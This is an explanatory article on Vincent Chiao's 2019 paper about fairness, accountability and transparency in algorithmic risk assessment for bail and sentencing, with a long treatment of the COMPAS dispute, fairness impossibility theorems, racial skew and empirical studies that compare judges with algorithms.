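# Vincent Chiao's 2019 article on fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithmic criminal justice

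## Chiao's article and the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

*Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* is an article by the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, published in the International Journal of Law in Context in June 2019. It discusses software that recommends how officials should treat people in the criminal process, for instance whom the police should investigate, whom a judge should keep in jail before trial, or how long a sentence should be. The software relies on statistical patterns in large collections of past cases. Legal scholars had objected that such data carry old biases into new decisions, that defendants cannot argue with an algorithm as they can with a judge, and that sometimes nobody can explain an algorithm's results. Chiao takes these objections seriously, but he holds that they count at least as heavily against the police officers, prosecutors and judges who now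 make the same decisions, largely by intuition. He thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it would improve on their record. He expects the answer to vary by use, and he says he is cautiously optimistic.

Chiao begins with racial bias in the data and proposes a way of comparing an algorithm with a judge at a single decision point. He then takes up nearly the opposite complaint, that an algorithm is too crude to do justice to the individual case. On accountability, he asks whether defendants should contest algorithms in court or whether a specialist regulator would check them better. Finally, he discusses intelligibility, which is whether at least an expert can understand why a decision method gives the results it does. In his conclusion, he doubts that the private firms behind most of these tools have incentives to serve the public, and he calls improving on American criminal justice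 a low bar.

Chiao earned a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University in 2006 and a law degree at Harvard in 2008. According to the University of Toronto's *Vincent Chiao* page, he is a professor and associate dean at the university's law faculty. He wrote *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2018). From October 2017 to January 2018 he worked as an Assistant Crown Attorney (a prosecutor) in Ontario, which may partly explain why so many of the article's examples come from Canadian bail law.

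### Bail, sentencing and risk assessment

In a bail decision, a court decides whether an arrested person may go home until the trial, perhaps on conditions or against a sum of money, or must wait in jail. The person has not yet been convicted, so the decision depends largely on whether they will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Sentencing comes after a conviction. The usual principle there is proportionality, that the sentence should match the seriousness of the crime, but the chance of another offence can also matter. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges use statistical tools to assess that chance, so long as the sentence stays within the guidelines.

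A risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. An official can make one from experience and intuition, which researchers call clinical judgment. A statistical tool computes one from recorded facts, such as age and past arrests, that its makers have found to be associated with later offending. Chiao stresses that bail law already requires officials to predict, so the only choice is how they do it. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, officials were using statistical scores by 2016 to inform decisions throughout the American criminal justice system, from setting bond amounts onward.

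That investigation examined the COMPAS tool and started the best-known dispute in the field. The main text of Chiao's article does not mention COMPAS or ProPublica, or discuss the mathematical results that came out of the dispute. But those results are the background to any argument about algorithmic fairness made in 2019, and they bear on Chiao's measure, which compares the racial make-up of the people entering a decision stage with that of the people singled out there.

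### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Race is not among the inputs. ProPublica reported that the company kept the exact calculations secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this secrecy in *State v. Loomis*. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

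ProPublica described its method in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county used the score mainly for pretrial release, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. To compare errors, it used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. It counted a person as a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The reporters treated every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

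| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had flagged as high risk. It was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants, so Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had not flagged, and it was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

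When ProPublica excluded "medium" scores and counted only scores of 8 and above, the gap in false positives grew in relative terms, to 16% for Black defendants against 5% for white defendants, so the choice of cutoff does not account for the gap. Longer criminal records don't explain all of it either. Chouldechova looked only at defendants who did not reoffend and adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the degree of the charge. The odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

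*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in the handling of screening dates that had left too many recidivists in the two-year data, raising the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only among people who did, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction.

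### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had picked the wrong test and should have compared predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. If that share is the same for both races, a high-risk label carries the same information about a person of either race. Chouldechova, who calls this property predictive parity, confirmed that COMPAS has it, at least roughly, at ProPublica's cutoff and at higher ones. In a separate rejoinder, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made a related defence, showing that COMPAS is well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race.

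ProPublica's own figures already contained the evidence for the reply, in the predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom the tool wrongly flagged make up 37% of all the Black defendants it flagged and 45% of all the Black defendants who did not reoffend. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged make up 41% of the white defendants it flagged but only 23% of those who did not reoffend. A judge looking at a high score has reason to care about how often flagged defendants do not reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend will care about the chance of being labelled high-risk anyway.

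### Why the two tests pull apart

The natural hope is that a better tool would pass both tests. Chouldechova showed that it cannot when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are free of error. Her proof rests on one identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, PPV is the (positive) predictive value, and *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The formula follows from the definitions of these terms, so it holds for any group and any tool that sorts people into high and low risk. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. Multiplying this share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of people wrongly flagged per reoffender. Multiplying that by *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, gives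 the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged.

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend. The tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
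| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk label is correct 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool labels the same share of reoffenders high-risk in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. This happens even though the tool treats the groups alike. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, and the resulting mistakes are spread over fewer people who would not have reoffended.

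To lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, the tool could flag only 125 of the group's members and would miss 85% of its reoffenders. Chouldechova did the same calculation with the Broward data and found that matching the white false positive rate would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal predictive values, which one can do by setting different cutoffs for the two groups.

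In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups are assigned the whole sample's predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%), so that only their base rates differ, the identity gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. Any tool of this accuracy would therefore be expected to produce most of the disparity that ProPublica reported, given those base rates, though the processing error makes the exact share uncertain.

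The base rates are suspect because they measure arrests rather than reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so many people in the "no new arrest" rows may well have reoffended. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, every number in the dispute is inaccurate, including those that support Northpointe.

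Writers disagree about whether an unavoidable disparity is also unfair, which is a moral question. Chouldechova considers what happens when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If everyone flagged in the example above spent twelve months in jail and everyone else went free, those who would never have reoffended would serve 4.8 months on average in group A and 1.2 in group B. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that such a gap is not evidence of unfairness. Equalizing false positive rates, he says, would require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. Judges would then have to detain some white defendants at scores at which they release Black defendants who are just as likely to be arrested again. Long does not conclude that the use of COMPAS is fair, only that unequal false positive rates do not show it to be unfair. His point about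 thresholds is hard to refute, but the burden of mistaken detention still falls more heavily on one group, as Chouldechova observes.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns a tool with a cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores read as probabilities. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in either group. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or if prediction is perfect.

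Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. If *x* and *y* must be the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then scores one and everyone else zero, which is perfect prediction. The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal, if only because one could give everyone the same score, though such a score would be of little use to a judge. Satisfying the conditions only approximately does not help much, since the data must then come close to allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates.

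Kleinberg and colleagues add that their result also applies when people assign the risk. A judge who estimates risk by intuition will also violate at least one of the conditions whenever base rates differ and foresight is imperfect. Unequal error rates in COMPAS are therefore no argument for going back to clinical judgment unless someone shows that judges do better with the same defendants, and ProPublica's analysis did not include that comparison. The Kleinberg paper that Chiao discusses is a different one, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which compared an algorithm with judges on bail decisions in New York City.

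## Racial fairness measured at each stage of the criminal process

### How a prediction can confirm itself

Chiao begins with arrest records. Suppose people with more past arrests are more likely to miss court or reoffend, and members of group A have more arrests on average than members of group B. A tool that relies on past arrests will then rate members of A as riskier. Chiao thinks whether this is fair depends on why they have more arrests. They may take part in more risky and aggressive behaviour for reasons unrelated to bias. Or both groups may offend equally often while the police watch A more closely, in which case denying bail because of past arrests makes an existing unfairness worse. He thinks the gap between men and women in criminal justice is mostly of the first sort. Drug arrests look different, because Black and white Americans report similar drug use in surveys, but Black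 users are more likely to come into contact with the criminal justice system, possibly because the police concentrate on open-air markets rather than sales in private homes.

Such data can make a prediction self-fulfilling. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year and the police patrol one twice as heavily, they might catch 40 offenders there and 20 in the other. Their records will show twice as much crime in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood, and if the department assigns patrols by those records, it will get the same figures next year.

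In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson draws the same distinction between distorted data and real differences in offending. She calculates that in 2017 the arrest rate of Black Americans was at least twice that of white Americans for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. She takes no position on how much of this reflects policing, but insists that the remedy depends on the answer. If policing has distorted the data, she argues, officials should predict some other event that they can measure fairly, or not predict at all. If offending really differs, any accurate method will reproduce the difference, and officials should instead change how they respond to risk, for instance by offering support instead of detention.

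Chiao answers the worry about self-fulfilling prediction by arguing that bail decisions rest on prediction anyway, and that a judge who reads a defendant's criminal record uses the same tainted information as the software. Mayson agrees, and expects judges to do worse than the software because they add their own biases and nobody can inspect their reasoning. She admits that the evidence for this is not conclusive. Chiao concludes that the useful question is which method of risk assessment best keeps earlier bias from growing.

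### Racial skew and accuracy

A criminal case passes through many decisions, from patrol and arrest to bail, sentence and parole, and each one determines who reaches the next. Chiao therefore proposes to look at one stage at a time. He compares the racial make-up of the people who enter a stage with that of the people singled out there, and calls the difference racial skew. He also asks how accurate the decisions are, measured for example by a weighted count of false positives and false negatives. Both measures apply to judges, algorithms and even lotteries.

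In an invented example, the police arrest 1,000 people, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Of the 1,000, 200 would reoffend if released. The jail has room for 300. The constrained algorithm must keep group A's share of the detainees equal to its share of the arrestees, while the unconstrained one picks the 300 people with the highest scores.

| | Judges | Constrained algorithm | Unconstrained algorithm | Lottery (on average) |
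|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained from group A | 210 | 180 | 198 | 180 |
| Group A's share of detainees | 70% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Added racial skew | 10 points | 0 | 6 points | 0 |
| Detainees who would have reoffended | 90 | 120 | 130 | 60 |
| Detainees who would not have | 210 | 180 | 170 | 240 |
| Reoffenders released | 110 | 80 | 70 | 140 |

Both algorithms are more accurate than the judges and add less skew. If only skew and accuracy matter, there is no reason to keep the judges' method and no need to decide how much accuracy to give up for less skew. Chiao notes that the choice would be just as easy if one method were better on one measure and no worse on the other. The lottery shows why he needs both measures, since it adds no skew but detains the wrong people most of the time.

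Choosing between the two algorithms is harder. Dropping the constraint stops ten more people from reoffending, but it also puts 18 more members of group A in jail and 18 fewer members of group B. Chiao says that this is a moral question for the political community, and that statistics can only show the consequences of each option. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies, Aziz Huq and others, proves that the safest rule applies one risk threshold to every defendant, and finds the same conflict in real data from Broward County. There, the single threshold produced stark racial disparities, and the rules that met common definitions of fairness were substantially worse for public safety.

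### What zero skew requires

A stage adds no skew exactly when it selects the same proportion of each group, though Chiao does not say so. The constrained algorithm detains 180 of 600 people from A and 120 of 400 from B, which is 30% of each. The judges detain 35% of A and 22.5% of B. Computer scientists call equal selection rates statistical parity. This is a third fairness criterion, in addition to the equal predictive values and equal error rates at issue in the COMPAS dispute, and it generally conflicts with both when base rates differ.

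In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool flagged 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Group A therefore made up half the pool but 71% of the people flagged, a skew of 21 points. To remove the skew and still flag 700 people, the tool would have to flag 350 in each group. But B contains only 200 reoffenders, so at least 150 of the people flagged there would be mistakes. The predictive value for B would fall from 60% to at most 57%, and the false positive rate for B would rise from 10% to at least 19%.

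Equal error rates fit no better. In the notation of Chouldechova's identity, the share of a group that a tool flags is

$$p(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

If a tool for predicting reoffending has the same error rates for two racial groups, it will flag a larger share of the group that reoffends at a higher rate. The only exception is a useless tool, one that flags reoffenders no more often than anyone else.

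Perfect prediction would not eliminate the skew either, although it would remove the conflict between equal predictive values and equal error rates. A tool that made no mistakes would flag all the reoffenders and nobody else. In this example, the reoffenders also number 500 in A and 200 in B, so the skew would still be 21 points. In ProPublica's Broward counts, Black defendants made up 60% of all Black and white defendants, 72% of those with medium or high scores and 66% of those whom the police arrested again. About half of the skew would therefore have remained even if COMPAS had predicted every arrest correctly.

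This fits poorly with Chiao's own starting point. He distinguished between a group offending more and the police watching it more, but either can produce the same skew at the bail stage, and we can't tell from the figure alone which one did. Mayson objects to statistical parity for a related reason. She argues that if offending really differs, ignoring the difference means missing more crimes by Black offenders, and since most crime is intraracial, the victims will mostly be Black too.

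The objection weakens Chiao's comparison less than it weakens the ideal of zero skew. He treats skew as a drawback to weigh against accuracy, and the judges and the algorithm assess the same arrestees, so the base rates are the same for both. When an algorithm is more accurate and adds less skew, as in the example, it doesn't matter how much of the skew was avoidable. If an algorithm is more accurate but adds more skew, one would want to know whether the extra skew comes from real differences in risk or from the policing that produced the data.

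### Bias from earlier stages, and Huq's alternative

A stage that adds no bias of its own still passes on the bias it receives. If group A makes up 60% of arrestees only because of uneven policing, and would otherwise make up half, the constrained algorithm will still draw 60% of its detainees from A. To undo the bias, it would have to detain a smaller proportion of A than of B. Small disparities also multiply across stages. Suppose the police, the prosecutor, the bail judge and the sentencing judge each select members of A at 1.2 times the rate for B. If A is half the population, it will be about two thirds of the people left at the end, although no single stage looks especially bad.

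Chiao concedes that any method is likely to carry earlier discrimination forward, and that even a completely neutral process would not guarantee racial fairness, because poverty and exclusion can affect who commits crimes. He says that remedying such disadvantages goes well beyond criminal justice.

Chiao says less about how earlier bias affects his measure of accuracy. When new arrests are used to measure reoffending, as in the Broward data, a method that detains more members of a heavily policed group will appear to have identified more reoffenders. Missed court dates are a better measure because they depend less on where the police patrol.

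In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes a broader standard based on whether a tool deepens racial stratification, meaning the lower social and economic position of Black Americans as a group. His test is whether the tool harms the minority group more than it benefits them. The benefits are mostly safety from crime. The harms include detention itself and the damage to families and neighbourhoods. He notes that one in four Black children experiences the incarceration of a parent.

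Huq would raise the risk threshold for detention until detaining the lowest-risk person above it does the group as much good as harm. Suppose preventing a crime does four units of good and detaining someone does one unit of harm. Detention is then worthwhile above a risk of 25%. If detaining a Black defendant also does half a unit of harm to the surrounding community, the threshold for Black defendants rises to 37.5%. For serious violence, Huq thinks these wider harms are comparatively too small to matter, so one threshold can apply to everyone. For minor offences, he favours a higher threshold for Black defendants, although he thinks American constitutional law would probably not allow it.

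Huq regards statistical parity as evidence at most, because it compares the burdens on two groups but not the benefits either group gets in return. His test also accounts for how many people are in jail, which Chiao's measure of skew does not. If the judges in the example detained 150 people instead of 300, and 105 of them came from A, the skew would still be ten points, but half as many members of A would be in jail. The weakness of Huq's proposal is that, as he admits, hardly anyone has measured the burdens it depends on. Chiao's comparison needs only data that courts could collect now, though it answers a narrower question.

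### Do algorithms predict better than judges?

Chiao's main evidence is the New York bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Released defendants with similar records may not show this either, because judges may have jailed the other defendants for reasons missing from the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain the New York team's solution in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts. Cases went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the team used the people whom lenient judges released to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions.

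In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Chiao stresses that the algorithm still predicted better than the judges when the researchers required the racial make-up of detainees to match that of arrestees. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seem to have paid too much attention to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

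Chiao says that this result, if robust, would favour the algorithm on both counts. Later work supports part of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges make such mistakes improved the results. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how one values release against the risk of misconduct.

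The New York model also differs from the tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of those tools rely on older and simpler statistics, and could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies of six pretrial tools measured the chance that a tool would rank a random person who went on to offend or miss court as higher risk than a random person who did not. That chance ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The research tool described in *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), also built on New York City data, was about equally accurate for each racial and ethnic group, but it misclassified Black defendants as high-risk more often than white or Hispanic defendants.

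Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately and as fairly as COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms beat the human participants. On the COMPAS data, participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right were 64% accurate, and those who did not were 62% accurate. COMPAS was 65% accurate, and a statistical model built by Lin and colleagues was 68% accurate. Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study contested the new findings.

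Neither experiment tested judges. The participants read short descriptions containing only relevant facts, whereas a judge also has to deal with police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for keeping clinical judgment, but they show that an elaborate commercial tool may add little to a simple rule.

### What happens when judges receive the scores

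In most courts, the judge sees the algorithm's score and then decides. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a study of this arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in real courtrooms. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the scores and a recommendation to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit.

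The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. With the PSA, the judge released 705 of 948 people on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. Without the PSA, the judge released 705 of 943 people this way. The judge required cash bail in the remaining cases.

The published counts also allow a rough test of Chiao's measure. Without the PSA, non-white people made up 47.4% of the cases and 51.3% of those where the judge required cash, a skew of 3.9 points. With the PSA, the figures were 46.5% and 47.7%, a skew of 1.2 points. The skew was smaller with the PSA, as Chiao would hope, but in a sample of this size the difference could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. They did see some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

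A later analysis of the trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, also found no significant effect on the judges' false positive or false negative rates, for any racial group or either sex. The judges followed the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time. Judges deciding on their own did better than the PSA's recommendations, which would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often. So far, the results of this comparison have varied between tools, as Chiao expected.

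Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that comparisons between people and algorithms have had mixed results, and that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with somewhat less incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

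One reason for the small effects is that judges often override the scores. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that race helped predict how judges departed from a sentencing tool's recommendations, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Racial disparities can therefore arise after the algorithm has produced a score, and comparing the tool alone with judges alone would miss them.

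Some overrides, however, are improvements. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a very good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a court could gain more by identifying which judges' overrides help than by forbidding overrides or allowing them all.

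## Individual treatment and the comparison with actual judges

The judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova's study seem to have noticed things that it didn't include. Many lawyers think all good judging works this way. They say that every case is unique, and that a person can respond to whatever matters in it, while an algorithm responds only to the facts its makers chose to include. Chiao calls this demand for attention to the particular case "individualised tailoring".

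Chiao's clearest example is the mandatory minimum sentence, which he treats as a very simple algorithm that gives anyone convicted of a certain crime at least a certain punishment. Such a rule will sometimes be too harsh, but Chiao thinks it is a mistake to infer that every algorithm is too crude, because a machine-learning model can use hundreds or thousands of features. A four-by-four grid of pixels can't show the Mona Lisa, he says, but it doesn't follow that no digital image can. The comparison makes the tools that courts actually use seem more detailed than they are. The Public Safety Assessment has only nine inputs, so it is closer to the small grid.

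### Three ways to read the objection

The objection could mean that courts need not treat like cases alike. Taken literally, Chiao says, this rejects the rule of law. It would also count against judges as well as algorithms, because statutes and precedents also limit what judges may consider. A milder and more plausible version is that two judges can properly reach different results, since sentences of ten and twelve months may both be proportionate to the same burglary. Chiao accepts this but denies that it counts against algorithms, since an algorithm can recommend a range. The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which he describes as an algorithm on paper, recommended ranges. A court could likewise require judges to consult a risk score but let them decide the unclear cases. He adds that a case without a single right answer can still have many wrong ones. If judges hold unemployment against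 defendants, and the data show that it hardly affects reoffending, a tool can correct for this without dictating the result.

Others may accept that like cases deserve like treatment but hold that no two cases are alike in every relevant way. Chiao replies that the law often doesn't require them to be. Canadian bail law allows detention to ensure a person comes to court, to protect the public, or to maintain confidence in the administration of justice. On each ground, the court asks whether this person passes a threshold, not how they compare with anyone else. If one defendant is dangerous because of a long record and another because of the circumstances of the alleged crime, the court may detain both. A defender of the objection would have to show that no two people could ever pose equal risks. Chiao admits that sentencing involves more comparison, and that the public-confidence ground is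 more open-ended, since it refers to "all the circumstances".

This answer shows that a statistical tool has to compare defendants, even though a court does not. The tool estimates a person's risk from what other people with similar records went on to do, so the quality of the estimate depends on which similarities it uses. It therefore matters a great deal whether algorithms miss relevant features, as the last reading of the objection claims.

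Chiao regards whether algorithms can treat people as individuals as an empirical question, with a separate answer for each use. He accepts that algorithms may never respond to everything that police, prosecutors and judges notice, but he also questions how much these officials do notice. They often decide about arrest, bail and pleas quickly and with little information. He cites a large literature showing that judges are affected by irrelevant things, including the time of day, the victim's appearance and how soon the next election is. He argues that algorithms should be compared with the proven record of existing courts, not with human judgment at its best.

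Chiao also argues that someone who insists every case is unique can't identify racial bias in sentencing. Suppose a Black defendant gets twelve months for a burglary and a white defendant with a similar record gets eight. Calling the difference biased means claiming that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, which someone who denies that any two cases are comparable can't do. He mentions studies that found racial disparity in federal sentencing rising with the demise of the Guidelines, though a correlation doesn't prove that the added discretion caused the rise. His argument works only against the extreme view, because a lawyer who merely wants judges to consider facts that the software leaves out can still compare cases.

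Chiao accepts a limited version of the objection. Two people with the same score may differ in a way that affects their risk and that a judge would notice. He expects this problem to shrink as the technology matures. Until then, he thinks it is a reason to keep the final decision sensitive to the facts of the case, but not to reject algorithms. He thinks algorithms hold the most promise in routine cases, where courts spend little time on each defendant, rather than in the rare cases that are intensely contested.

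### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bears on how individualised routine decisions are in practice. It does not cite Chiao, but its question is close to his. It studies bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a court-approved settlement in 2019, the county has released most people arrested for misdemeanours without a hearing. The rest, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while on pretrial release, go before a magistrate, who either grants a personal bond, which means release with no upfront payment, or sets money bail. The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025 and 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases.

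For each magistrate, the team looked for decision trees that reproduced the magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and whether they have more than one previous warrant, with a decision at the end of each path. Each path had at most five questions. Several trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the team collected every tree that scored within 1% of the best one, which gave between 7 and 1,188 trees per magistrate. If none of a magistrate's trees reproduced the decision in a case, the team called the case unexplainable. The share of unexplainable cases ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall.

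The team then removed the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, this tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. It was about equally accurate on refusals and grants, so its accuracy did not come from simply predicting the more common outcome. But removing the hard cases inflates these figures. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate matched between about 60% and 99% of decisions, and for one magistrate the figure rose from 66% to 92% afterwards. If 18% of cases are removed and a tree matches 85% of the rest, it accounts for only about 70% of all the decisions.

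Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork in 100 of the unexplained cases. In each, they found an error on the form, a fact about another jurisdiction that was missing from the county's data, or a detail that only the magistrate had. Two of the cases were family assaults of the same class, with similar entries in the data. The magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, but refused one to a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and had hit their three-month-old child.

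The study classifies such details as noise. That makes sense if the aim is to describe a magistrate's usual rule, but a critic of algorithms would say that these details are the reason for having a magistrate. An algorithm using the county's data could not have told the two assaults apart. Chiao concedes this problem, and the study gives a rough idea of its size, although form errors account for an unknown part of the 18%. The study also lends some support to his optimism, because the county could start recording how serious an assault was.

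The comparison between magistrates is more favourable to Chiao. When the team matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of the cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Age was important for all 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of them, though this could reflect other facts correlated with race.

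If every magistrate refused a personal bond at random 82.5% of the time, two decisions would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), not the 50% that the study seems to assume when it compares the 55% with random guessing. The 76% is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially as the team had already removed the unexplained cases. The 55% suggests that magistrates differ a great deal in how often they refuse or in which cases, unless the matched cases included more grants than the data as a whole. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, for instance in the share of defendants who were poor or had immigration holds.

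Even so, a defendant's freedom seems to depend heavily on who is on duty, which is hard to describe as sensitivity to the individual. Manchanda and colleagues didn't check who reoffended or missed court, so their study doesn't show that an algorithm would do better. A decision tree that copies a magistrate's decisions also copies the mistakes. They themselves oppose replacing magistrates, partly because someone must be able to correct wrong data.

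### The comparative standard

Throughout the article, Chiao judges algorithms by whether they would improve on the officials who now make the decisions. This standard assumes that officials have to make predictions anyway, that they show the same kinds of faults as algorithms, and that we can recognise an improvement.

Officials clearly have to predict at a bail hearing, but the need is less obvious at sentencing, where a judge could go by the seriousness of the crime alone. Before asking whether a tool predicts reoffending better than a judge, one has to decide whether the risk of reoffending should count and, if so, how much. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that algorithms draw attention away from this question.

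Solove and Matsumi mainly target what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people do it so badly. They never cite Chiao's article, though it can sound like an example. They name other writers, including Cass Sunstein, Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor. They object that human failings don't show that algorithms are better, and Chiao would agree, since he wants evidence for each use. They also argue that an algorithm changes the nature of the decision by favouring whatever is easy to count, which would be more troubling for him if true. A bail hearing about whether someone is dangerous could become a hearing about their score, and a comparison of error rates wouldn't show the change.

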